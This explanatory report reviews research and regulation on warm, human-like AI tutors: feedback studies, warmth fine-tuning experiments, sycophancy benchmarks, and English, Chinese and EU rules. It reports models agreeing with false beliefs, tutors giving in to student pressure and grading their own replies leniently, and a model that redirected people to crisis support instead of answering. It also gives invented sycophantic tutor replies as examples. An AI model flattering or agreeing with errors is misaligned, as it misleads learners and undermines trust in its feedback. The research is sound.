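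How the effects of human-like features change over time may matter most for a tutor in daily use, but few researchers have studied this. Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment with British adults found that most of a sociable chatbot's extra appeal wore off, though those users weren't trying to learn anything. Students who used Betty's Brain with a robot beside them enjoyed it more at first, but most of that advantage disappeared within a single session.

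## When does a warm tone get in the way of teaching?

Most human-like features seem to do students little harm, even when they don't help much. Warmth is a more serious worry because a tutor often has to tell students they are wrong, and a friendly manner may make that harder.

An AI tutor can go easy on a struggling student by wording its messages gently, agreeing that a wrong answer is right, or giving away the right answer. Only the wording is a matter of tone. A tutor can agree with a mistake in a neutral tone, or kindly refuse to give the answer. Much of the evidence that warmth harms teaching is about tutors agreeing with mistakes or giving away answers.

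### Praise that hides the mistake

The simplest conflict is that encouragement can replace a correction, as it did in many of the novice tutors' replies in MRBench. Older research on feedback suggests that praise alone does little. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effects from earlier experiments and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in more than a third of cases.

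Hattie and Timperley (2007) break these results down by type of feedback in *The Power of Feedback*. Feedback with praise had an average effect of 0.09 on performance, compared with 0.34 for feedback without praise and −0.14 for discouraging feedback. In the other reviews they collected, praise had an average effect of 0.14, compared with 1.10 for cues that helped students with the task. These averages come from different experiments, so part of the gap may reflect differences in the tasks and students.

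Hattie and Timperley argue that praise such as "Good girl" or "Great effort" is about the student and contains too little information about the task. They make an exception for praise tied to how the student did the work.

Praising the person may also backfire. Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, told some fifth-graders that they must be smart and others that they must have worked hard. All of them then struggled with a harder set of problems. On a final easy set, the children praised for being smart did worse than at the start, and those praised for effort did better. But Li and Bates (2019) found that praising intelligence did not harm performance among several hundred children in China. The evidence against empty praise is therefore stronger than the evidence against praising ability.

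### Training a model to be warm

Warmth might also make the model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five language models, from a small Llama model to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. The new replies used more empathy, informal language and validation of the user.

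They then fine-tuned each model on these replies, continuing its training on a small set of examples so that it would pick up their style. Human raters found the fine-tuned models warmer, and the models also scored higher on the warmth measure that Cheng and colleagues had built from GPT-2.

Next, the models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm models got more wrong, and the gap changed when the questions included a sentence about the user's feelings or beliefs.

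| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel down and agrees that the Earth is flat. The abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions, so that range presumably describes the worst cases.

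This experiment doesn't fully separate tone from agreement, because the warm replies included validation. A model trained on thousands of validating replies may learn to validate, whatever its tone. But agreement can't explain the extra errors on plain questions, where the user had expressed no belief to agree with.

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Scores on a standard test of school maths barely changed after warmth training, which is reassuring for maths tutors, but that test includes no upset students or wrong answers to correct.

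### Is the warmth or the training data to blame?

In an October reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning data caused much of the damage. They rebuilt the set of ChatGPT conversations at about ten times the size and made three versions, one with the original replies, one with every reply made warm, and one with the tone matched to the topic. They fine-tuned three small models on each version. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the three models, along with an empathy score.

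| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| General knowledge | 56 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| Medical knowledge | 64 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| School maths | 68 | 55 | 60 | 62 |
| Empathy score | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The models lost about as much accuracy from the original replies as from the warm ones, and in maths they lost more from the originals, so warmth can't be responsible for the loss.

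That seems to contradict the cold-style result, but both could be right. GPT-4o rewrote the cold replies to be direct and concise, which may have offset some of the damage from the old conversations. The models also differed in size. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while Ibrahim and colleagues tested the cold style on much larger ones. Neither study compared warm replies with original replies on a large model, which would be the most direct way to settle this.

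Shi and colleagues also found some evidence against warmth. Most of the loss in accuracy disappeared when they used a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. But when every reply in this set was warm, all three models became less honest on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes. Their scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. When the tone matched the topic, the scores were 42%, 51% and 62%, respectively. A tutor faces similar pressure when a student insists on a wrong answer.

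Many developers only write instructions for a model and never retrain it, so Shi and colleagues' tests of warm instructions are also relevant. As the instructions became warmer, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on maths word problems fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6%. An instruction to save the warmth for emotional messages kept accuracy within 1.1 points of the original score. A small Llama model instead improved from 39% to 65% with a very warm instruction. Shi and colleagues suspect that the detailed wording helped it reason. A developer would therefore have to test a warm instruction on the model they use.

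They also added emotional messages to 1,664 questions, since a student might well write that they have been stuck for hours and feel stupid. Maths accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points in five of the six models and rose by 11 in the sixth. Honesty improved in all six, so a user's distress doesn't always make a model more willing to say false things. On medical questions, one Llama model's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering. The models in TutorCaseBench made a similar mistake when they comforted a student who only needed their work checked.

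### Tutors that give in

Sycophancy in tutoring is easier to isolate, because researchers can have a student push back and see whether the tutor changes its answer. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) does this with 360 common misconceptions in six subjects. In each conversation, a simulated student states the misconception, the tutor replies, and the student presses for agreement using one of three kinds of pressure. The student's confidence also varies. Only the tutor's second reply is scored.

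The tutors were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each gave in about 14% of the time, but to different kinds of pressure.

| Pressure | Example | GPT-5.2 gave in (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The student's notes support the wrong answer | 16.8 | 15.3 |
| Feelings | "Please don't tell me I'm wrong again..." | 18.1 | 8.9 |
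| Advanced jargon | The student brings relativity into a beginner's physics problem | 7.7 | 17.9 |

These results measure whether tutors agree with a misconception, not their tone. A sympathetic reply passes if it corrects the misconception and doesn't blur the correction to spare the student's feelings. Appeals to feelings were the most effective pressure on GPT-5.2 but the least effective on Claude, so kindness can't be the only reason tutors give in.

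The true rate may be higher than 14%. The two tutors also served as judges, and GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 replies the judges disagreed on and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and labelled 10 sycophantic. If the same share of all the passed replies were sycophantic, the overall rate would be about 23%, although 98 replies is a small sample. They did this labelling themselves, and they note that a kind correction can be hard to distinguish from politely backing down.

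A student can influence a model just by mentioning an answer. In *Check My Work?* (2025), the small model GPT-4.1-nano was up to 15% more accurate when a simulated student mentioned the correct answer, and up to 15% less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong one. Students who already know the material would therefore get better help than those who don't. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) adds that students may trust an AI's feedback without noticing that it depends on what they said earlier.

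### Do students prefer the tutor that agrees?

If students liked an agreeable tutor better, satisfaction ratings would reward sycophancy. The closest experiment is in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), which had 24 undergraduates fix two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the student's misconceptions from another model, but one had instructions to agree with those misconceptions and the other was free to correct them. Students barely noticed the difference between the two chatbots.

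With the correcting chatbot, students closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and the best score the researchers had achieved. With the agreeing chatbot, they closed 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots similar questions, with similar numbers of misconceptions, but they spent about 47% of their interactions with the agreeing chatbot following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the correcting one.

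Students also rated how sure they were of 12 true or false statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. The correcting chatbot made them less sure of their wrong beliefs, while the agreeing one left those beliefs about as strong as before. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly, so this is evidence of a change in confidence more than of new knowledge.

Students nevertheless rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, though they thought the correcting chatbot offered more alternative ideas and improved their program more. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a difference, 17 of the 24 mentioned nothing related to sycophancy, including 12 who noticed no difference. Some blamed themselves for the agreeing chatbot's poor advice, thinking they had asked the wrong questions.

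So the students didn't prefer the tutor that gave in, but their ratings barely showed that it was failing them. Chi and colleagues' readers similarly often missed endorsement in supportive replies. Bo and colleagues tested students' beliefs only minutes after they used each chatbot, so an exam some weeks later would better test whether sycophancy leads to high satisfaction and poor learning.

Both chatbots could be warm. In the researchers' illustration, the agreeing chatbot calls a mistaken idea "well-founded", while the correcting one begins with "Great idea" before explaining the misconception. Students had mixed feelings about a cheerful tone. Two said friendliness encouraged them to ask questions, while another saw agreeableness as a warning sign and said they would "rather have the chatbot be rude".

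### Students who only want the answer

Students may also dislike a tutor that withholds the answer, however kind it is. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether students follow a tutor's hints and questions in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*. They had GPT-5-mini score each student message in more than 9,000 chats and averaged the scores for each chat. A score of 1 means the student followed the tutor's lead, and −1 means the student ignored it and pursued their own aims.

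In four collections of the kind researchers use to build and test tutors, the averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, but many of the "students" were language models. Real students averaged only 0.30 and 0.36 with two university chatbots designed to give hints, and about zero with two chatbots not designed to do so. Students on Khan Academy, an online learning site, averaged 0.68, but that collection contained chats chosen as good examples.

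In one of the research collections, real students working with human tutors averaged 0.76. Part of the difference may be social, since it feels rude to ignore a person's question but not a chatbot's. But the human tutors also started the conversation and kept it on a single problem, while students started the chats with the university bots and could ask anything.

Neagu and colleagues argue that skipping the hints isn't always bad for learning, because a student may know exactly what they need or may have been stuck for hours. They didn't measure what the students learned, though, and two people who checked the scores agreed with about 79% of them. Their results are about giving answers, so they don't show whether a warm tone makes students more or less willing to follow hints. A tutor that gives in to students who skip the hints may look successful, as the Berkeley tutors did when they revealed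 the answer.

### Keeping the kindness and the correction

A cold tutor isn't necessarily better, because students who feel ignored may give up. The supervising teachers in the LearnLM trial stepped in when students got frustrated, but nobody tested how many students would have left otherwise. The claim that unsympathetic tutors lose students is therefore plausible but unproven.

A tutor can respond to frustration without becoming worse at teaching, at least in simulations. Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, paired videos of real people's faces with a simulated student who often said nothing. Software measured facial muscle movements and converted them into short descriptions, such as "slightly knits eyebrows", which the tutor read along with the conversation. The researchers tested this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and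 Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 320 conversations each.

Five people compared replies to the same conversation from tutors with and without these descriptions. A preference for the tutor with descriptions counted as 1, a preference for the other as −1, and a tie as 0.

| Model | Responds to the student's expression | Clearer and more effective teaching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
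| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The raters found the tutors with descriptions better on both counts. This may be because a tutor that is told a student is frowning explains the step again, which is both kinder and better teaching. An LLM judge rated GPT-5.1's teaching higher with the descriptions but Gemini's higher without them. The people in the videos were imitating expressions on request, and no real student was trying to learn. The experiment therefore shows that responding to a student's expression doesn't have to make explanations worse, but it doesn't show that this helps anyone learn.

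Training may be able to separate warmth from compliance too. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that made models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss on a general knowledge test. The researchers looked for directions in the models' internal calculations that correspond to warmth and to compliance, and measured the overlap as the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

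$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{warm}} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\text{comply}}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{warm}}\rVert \, \lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{comply}}\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two directions are the same, so making a model warmer would also make it more compliant, while 0 means that they are independent. Fine-tuning reduced the overlap in all four models, though only modestly in two of them, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory. Complying with unsafe requests is different from agreeing that a wrong answer is right, so a tutor would need a separate test.

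The two are fairly easy to separate in a single reply. Suppose a student adds ½ and ⅓ by adding the tops and the bottoms, and gets 2/5. After a first correction, the student writes that they have been at this for an hour and begs the tutor not to say they're wrong again. The table shows an invented sycophantic reply and a rewrite of each part.

| Sycophantic reply | Rewrite | What the change does |
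|---|---|---|
| "You've worked so hard on this!" | "An hour is a long time to spend on one sum, so let's find out what's going wrong." | Recognises the frustration and offers help |
| "Adding the tops and the bottoms makes sense, so 2/5 is basically right." | "2/5 can't be right, because it's less than the ½ you started with. You can only add the tops when the pieces are the same size." | Names the mistake and gives the student a way to check the answer |
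| "Be proud of yourself!" | "How many sixths are there in ½?" | Gives the student a step they can probably do |

The rewrite contains no praise because the student hasn't yet done anything right in this sum. If the student answers "three", the tutor can say that's correct and ask about ⅓. On Kasneci and Kasneci's rubric, the sycophantic reply would fail and the rewrite would pass. On MRBench's tone criterion, the sycophantic reply would count as encouraging, while a strict rater might call the rewrite neutral.

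## Should an AI tutor for children present itself as a person?

A tutor can respond to a child's frustration without claiming to feel anything. The English government wants AI products in schools to work that way, according to the Department for Education's product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2026). The department first published standards in January 2025 and added the rules on human-like design on 19 January 2026.

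### What the English standards ask for

The department expects developers not to "anthropomorphise products" or imply that they have emotions, consciousness, personhood or an identity. This affects most of the features that make a chatbot feel like a companion.

| Part of the tutor | What the department expects |
|---|---|
| Wording | Phrases about function, such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data", instead of "I think" |
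| Identity | No names, descriptions, avatars or characters that suggest a person |
| Relationship | No attempt to build one, and no lines such as "You can trust me" or "No one else will understand" |
| Personal topics | No questions that draw out a student's feelings or private life |
| Praise | No flattery, such as "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" |
| Time | Prompts to take breaks, and a limit after which the session ends until a member of staff resets it |

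The main exception is role-play. A tutor can say "I" and play a character, such as a waiter in a French lesson, if the activity has a time limit and a teaching purpose and the screen makes clear that it is a role-play.

Products should also record how long each student uses them and check for signs of attachment, such as repeated greetings or reluctance to end a session. If a pattern looks worrying, the product should alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. A tutor therefore has to detect when a child talks about feelings, though it shouldn't invite the child to do so.

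The standards are guidance for England, written mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. They set no penalties, though some overlap with binding laws on data protection and online safety. Schools can use the standards to decide what to buy, which may give the guidance more force than its legal status suggests. A supplier is responsible even for parts of a product that it didn't build, so if its tutor runs on another firm's language model, it is responsible for how that model talks. But the standards cover products for educational settings, so they do little for a child who asks a general chatbot for homework help at home.

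Some tutors that teach well would fail. A developer who reused LearnLM's instructions from the first Eedi trial, which included a human name and an order to hide that the tutor was a bot, would now break the rules on names and on deceiving users.

### Dependence, displacement and trust

The department says it aims to prevent harm to children's emotional and social development, including emotional dependence, in which a child feels they need the chatbot and gets upset without it. Another worry is that time with a chatbot displaces time with people, so the department wants products to suggest asking a classmate or teacher. The third worry is misplaced trust, which could lead a child to accept a wrong explanation or tell the chatbot a secret that an adult ought to hear.

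Schools Week's *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* reports that Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary when the standards came out, thought the rules on human-like design were particularly important for younger pupils and those with special educational needs or disabilities.

The most alarming cases come from outside schools. Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) notes that general-purpose chatbots and companion apps have won children's trust and then coached them to harm themselves. Those products weren't designed for children or for learning, so the cases show how bad the outcome can be but are weak evidence of how likely it is with a tutor that only discusses a school subject such as fractions.

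Brookings also reports that the teachers' association in the Canadian province of Alberta, which has 50,000 members, passed three resolutions in May 2026. One opposes any AI in schools that simulates friendship, counselling or intimate relationships. Another accepts simulated historical figures if they are clearly labelled and serve a particular lesson. The third requires a living person's consent before a program imitates them. The resolutions influence provincial policy but aren't strictly binding.

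Phil McRae, the association's executive officer, told Brookings that eight in ten Alberta teachers use AI very regularly, so they are hardly against it in general. He objects that nobody has worked out who would answer for a chatbot that tells a child "I'm your friend". By contrast, schools check the police record of every adult who works with children, even volunteers, and a teacher who breaks professional rules can lose the right to teach. He also fears that poorer schools will get chatbots instead of counsellors. These are the views of one official speaking for his members, and they rest more on principle than on measured effects. McRae admits that the details are unsettled, including whether a general chatbot counts as human-like because a student could ask it to play a friend.

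More than 1,000 pupils took part in school discussions during 2025, and Davies, in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, describes how their views fed into England's new standards. His organisation, Connected by Data, helped with the consultation. Pupils asked for a "schools mode", which he sees reflected in the rule that a tutor shouldn't give full solutions by default. They also wanted proof that a tool is safe, accurate and fair before schools use it, and a say in deciding whether it is ready.

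Davies doesn't say that pupils asked for a tutor that avoids "I", so the consultation is better evidence for the rule on answers than for the rule on wording. He also doubts that developers can easily comply, because they build on models that companies have tuned towards flattery and quick answers.

One argument for a human-like tutor is that some children have nobody at home who can help with maths, and a friendly tutor might keep them working. But the students who respond most to friendliness may also be the most at risk. In Tian and Qiu's experiments, human-like features had stronger effects on lonelier students. A tutor that is plainly a program also has an advantage, since some students in Vu and colleagues' study felt freer to make mistakes when they thought no person was watching.

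### Does "I" make a chatbot seem human?

The ban on "I think" is the most specific of the English rules and the easiest to test. Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, compare it with two experiments and conclude that rules about wording may not address the underlying safety problem. Hills runs EdTechnical, a podcast about education technology. Henkel is an Oxford researcher who helped build Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor, so he has an interest in what developers are allowed to do.

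In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses of 1,485 American adults aged 18 to 77. Each person clicked through 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and read ready-made answers from what looked like a chatbot. Half saw answers that began "Here's what I found", and half saw the same answers beginning "Here's what the system found". Half of each group also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud.

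After each answer, people rated how accurate it was and how risky it would be to rely on that answer if it were wrong. At the end, they rated the chatbot's trustworthiness and scored the chatbot on five scales, such as machine-like to human-like, for a total of up to 25 points.

The pronoun made no difference to any of these ratings, and the voice made only a small difference. The voice's coefficient of 0.27 is the distance from the overall average, so people who heard the voice scored the chatbot about 0.54 points higher than people who only read the text. They also rated the answers as more accurate, although the words were the same.

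The result for "I" is less reassuring than it looks. Cohn and colleagues point out that people may have stopped reading an opening line that they saw 20 times in a row. The experiment also changed only one word in a search report. It didn't test sentences like "I'm so proud of you" or "I think you're nearly there", in which a tutor uses "I" to claim a feeling or an opinion.

An earlier and larger analysis of the same data gave a different result. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) used all 2,165 participants and found that "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky. For careers, the effect was the opposite. Effects that change direction between topics may be chance, and "I" had no overall effect in that analysis either. But misplaced trust could do the most damage with medication, so the question deserves a better experiment.

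The youngest participants, aged 18 to 26, found the chatbot less human-like than any other age group did, at 1.14 points below average. Extending that trend to ten-year-olds would be a mistake, because younger students tend to see robots as more human than older ones do.

### A month of daily conversations

The other experiment Hills and Henkel cite is about dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults, average age 40, to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, some from OpenAI and the others from the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, such as what they were grateful for, impersonal topics, or a free choice of topic.

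The table compares the voices with text at the end of the month. The figures are adjusted for people's starting scores and how long they talked each day. Negative numbers mean a lower score than the text group's. The last column shows how people who talked longer each day differed from people who talked less.

| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | With more daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | Higher |
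| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | Higher |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | Higher |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | No clear difference | +0.03 (not significant) | Lower |

Hills and Henkel take this to mean that a more human-like voice did no harm, and that how much people used the chatbot and how they saw it mattered more. This is a fair summary of the table, but the adjustment for time hides something. People talked for 4.35 minutes a day by text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. If a human-like voice leads people to talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, then the voice causes some of the dependence:

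$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{extra minutes} \times \text{effect of each minute}$$

The table shows only direct effects. For emotional dependence, the coefficient for daily use was 0.10. If that is per minute, the engaging voice's total effect is −0.11 + 1.81 × 0.10, or about +0.07, which is slightly worse than text. If the coefficient is for a larger unit of time, the voice would keep some of its advantage.

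Either way, the calculation assumes that longer use causes dependence, which the trial can't show. The researchers randomly assigned the voices but not how long people used them, so people who were becoming dependent may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so nobody knows how the participants' loneliness would have changed without one.

The study by Fang and colleagues is also a poor test of human-like wording, because the text chatbot, which was the ordinary ChatGPT, used warmer language than either voice version. By an automatic count, 47% of its messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. It also validated users' feelings more often. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, its users ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than the voice users. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing makes it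 easier to confide, or that readers imagine whatever voice suits them.

People who saw the chatbot as a friend tended to depend on it more and socialise less, and those who trusted it more also depended on it more. A supporter of the English rules could say that the rules are meant to prevent the impression that a chatbot is a friend. But the researchers asked about these impressions only at the end of the study, so the dependence may have come first.

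The trial only partly supports keeping a tutor on its subject, as Rori's developers do, as a way for schools to avoid the problem. Among people who talked for longer, those with impersonal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own topics, although their social lives suffered less. The dependence score partly measures whether people feel they need the chatbot, so someone who relies on it for explanations may score higher without being attached to it. Rori's developers also arranged to pass worrying messages to an adult, which may help a child in trouble more than any choice of topic.

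### What researchers have seen with young children

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with schoolchildren. The closest evidence is about toys. *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes the first systematic study of how generative AI toys affect young children's development. Jenny Gibson, Emily Goodacre and their colleagues watched young children play with the toys over a year. They found that the toys could support language and communication, but were poor at pretend play and often misunderstood the children.

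A rule against relationships could increase the risk that an AI makes children feel told off for being affectionate. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a five-year-old who told a toy "I love you", and it replied with a "friendly reminder" to keep to the guidelines. That reply didn't encourage a relationship, but it may have felt like a scolding. The researchers worry that children could end up without comfort from the toy or from an adult. Developers who remove a tutor's affection therefore have to decide how it will respond to a child's. A reply such as "That's kind, but this is a computer program, so save your hugs for people" would meet the English rules without scolding the child.

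The wording rule is easy to check, a practical advantage that these studies don't measure. A developer can search a tutor's replies for "I think" in seconds, but someone has to read whole conversations to find attempts to build a relationship. The danger is that developers will do only the easy check. Current evidence suggests that time limits and alerts to staff are more likely to protect children than avoiding "I", though that evidence also comes from adults. A lifelike voice also seems to matter more than "I", but the department's list of features to avoid covers avatars and characters without mentioning voices.

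The rules against claiming feelings or using a false identity don't depend on any of these results. A program that tells a child it struggled with fractions at school is saying something false, and the child may not be able to tell.

### The rules in China and the European Union

China's measures on human-like AI services cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover education services without such interaction. Article 2 sets this scope, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text. Five government bodies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

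A tutor that only explains decimals is therefore exempt. If its developer adds a personality that comforts the child every evening, the tutor probably falls under the measures, and then several duties follow:

- The provider can't offer anyone under 18 virtual relatives, virtual partners or similar intimate relationships.
- For children under 14, a parent or guardian has to agree to any other human-like service.
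- The provider has to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- The provider can't aim to replace users' social contact or make them dependent.

Brookings includes friends among the virtual relationships that China forbids for minors. China's rule gives only relatives and partners as examples, so whether it covers virtual friends is open to interpretation.

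Unlike the English standards, the measures are binding. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider that refuses to correct a violation can be ordered to stop the service and fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. These fines are small for a large company, so the order to stop the service is the more serious threat. Enforcement depends on knowing who is a child. Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a commentary that supports the ban, says that companies' existing modes for minors are often a formality that teenagers can easily get around.

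Brookings notes that the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that identify or infer emotions in educational settings. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, and the European Commission reads the ban as covering faces, voices and other biometric data, not typed words. In a European school, the ban would probably apply to the tutor that Feng and colleagues tested, which read descriptions of students' facial movements, but it would not apply to a tutor that responds when a student types "I'm stuck."

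The three approaches can conflict. English schools are supposed to have products that detect "negative emotional cues in language or behaviour". A supplier that did this by watching students' faces could meet the English expectation but break European law, unless it could show that the purpose was safety.

### One mistake, four replies

MRBench's raters judge whether a reply sounds natural and encouraging, while the English standards cover whether it poses as a person or flatters the student. To compare the two, suppose a ten-year-old called Maya says that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 because 35 is bigger than 4. The four invented replies below all include the same question. The labels are the ones raters would probably choose.

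| Reply | Sounds natural | Tone | English standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brilliant thinking, Maya! I'm so happy we're doing this together. I think we should check the tenths. How many are in 0.35, and how many in 0.4?" | Yes | Encouraging | Fails |
| "Comparison incorrect. This system suggests comparing tenths. State the number of tenths in 0.35 and in 0.4." | No | Neutral | Passes |
| "Not quite. How many tenths are in 0.35, and how many in 0.4?" | Yes | Neutral | Passes |
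| "You're right to look at the digits after the point. The first one counts tenths. How many tenths are in 0.35, and how many in 0.4?" | Yes | Encouraging | Passes |

The first reply gets full marks for naturalness and tone but breaks England's standards in four ways, by flattering a wrong answer, claiming a feeling, suggesting a relationship and saying "I think". The second follows the department's preference for phrases about function so literally that it sounds like a machine. The third is what many good teachers would write, but it gets no credit for tone on MRBench.

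The fourth reply meets both sets of criteria. It doesn't use or need the word "I", because it is about Maya's work. Its encouragement is about something she really did, so it isn't flattery, and students who distrust praise from an AI may discount it less.

Small changes in wording can affect whether a reply seems to come from a person. "Let's check the tenths" sounds friendlier than "Check the tenths", but a strict reader could object that it presents the program as someone working with the child. The department doesn't mention "let's", and banning it would do little good. Features outside the text matter too. If the fourth reply came from a smiling avatar called Claire, it would fail the English standards, but its MRBench scores would stay the same because the raters see only the words.

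The two systems are hardest to reconcile when a child is upset. Suppose Maya adds, "I'm rubbish at maths and no one will help me." The department lists "no one will help" as a sign of distress that products should detect. A tutor that answered "I know exactly how you feel, and I'll always be here for you!" would probably earn both desirable labels on MRBench, but it would also be claiming a feeling and promising a relationship to a child who may be distressed.

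A reply that meets the standards might be: "Mixing up tenths and hundredths doesn't make anyone rubbish at maths. Your teacher can help with this, so please tell them you're finding it hard. If you'd like to carry on now, how many tenths are in 0.35?" The product might also alert the safeguarding lead.

The department asks for "non-validating" language in such cases, presumably so that a program doesn't confirm a child's bleak view of herself. A strict reading could rule out "That sounds frustrating", which a kind teacher might well say first.
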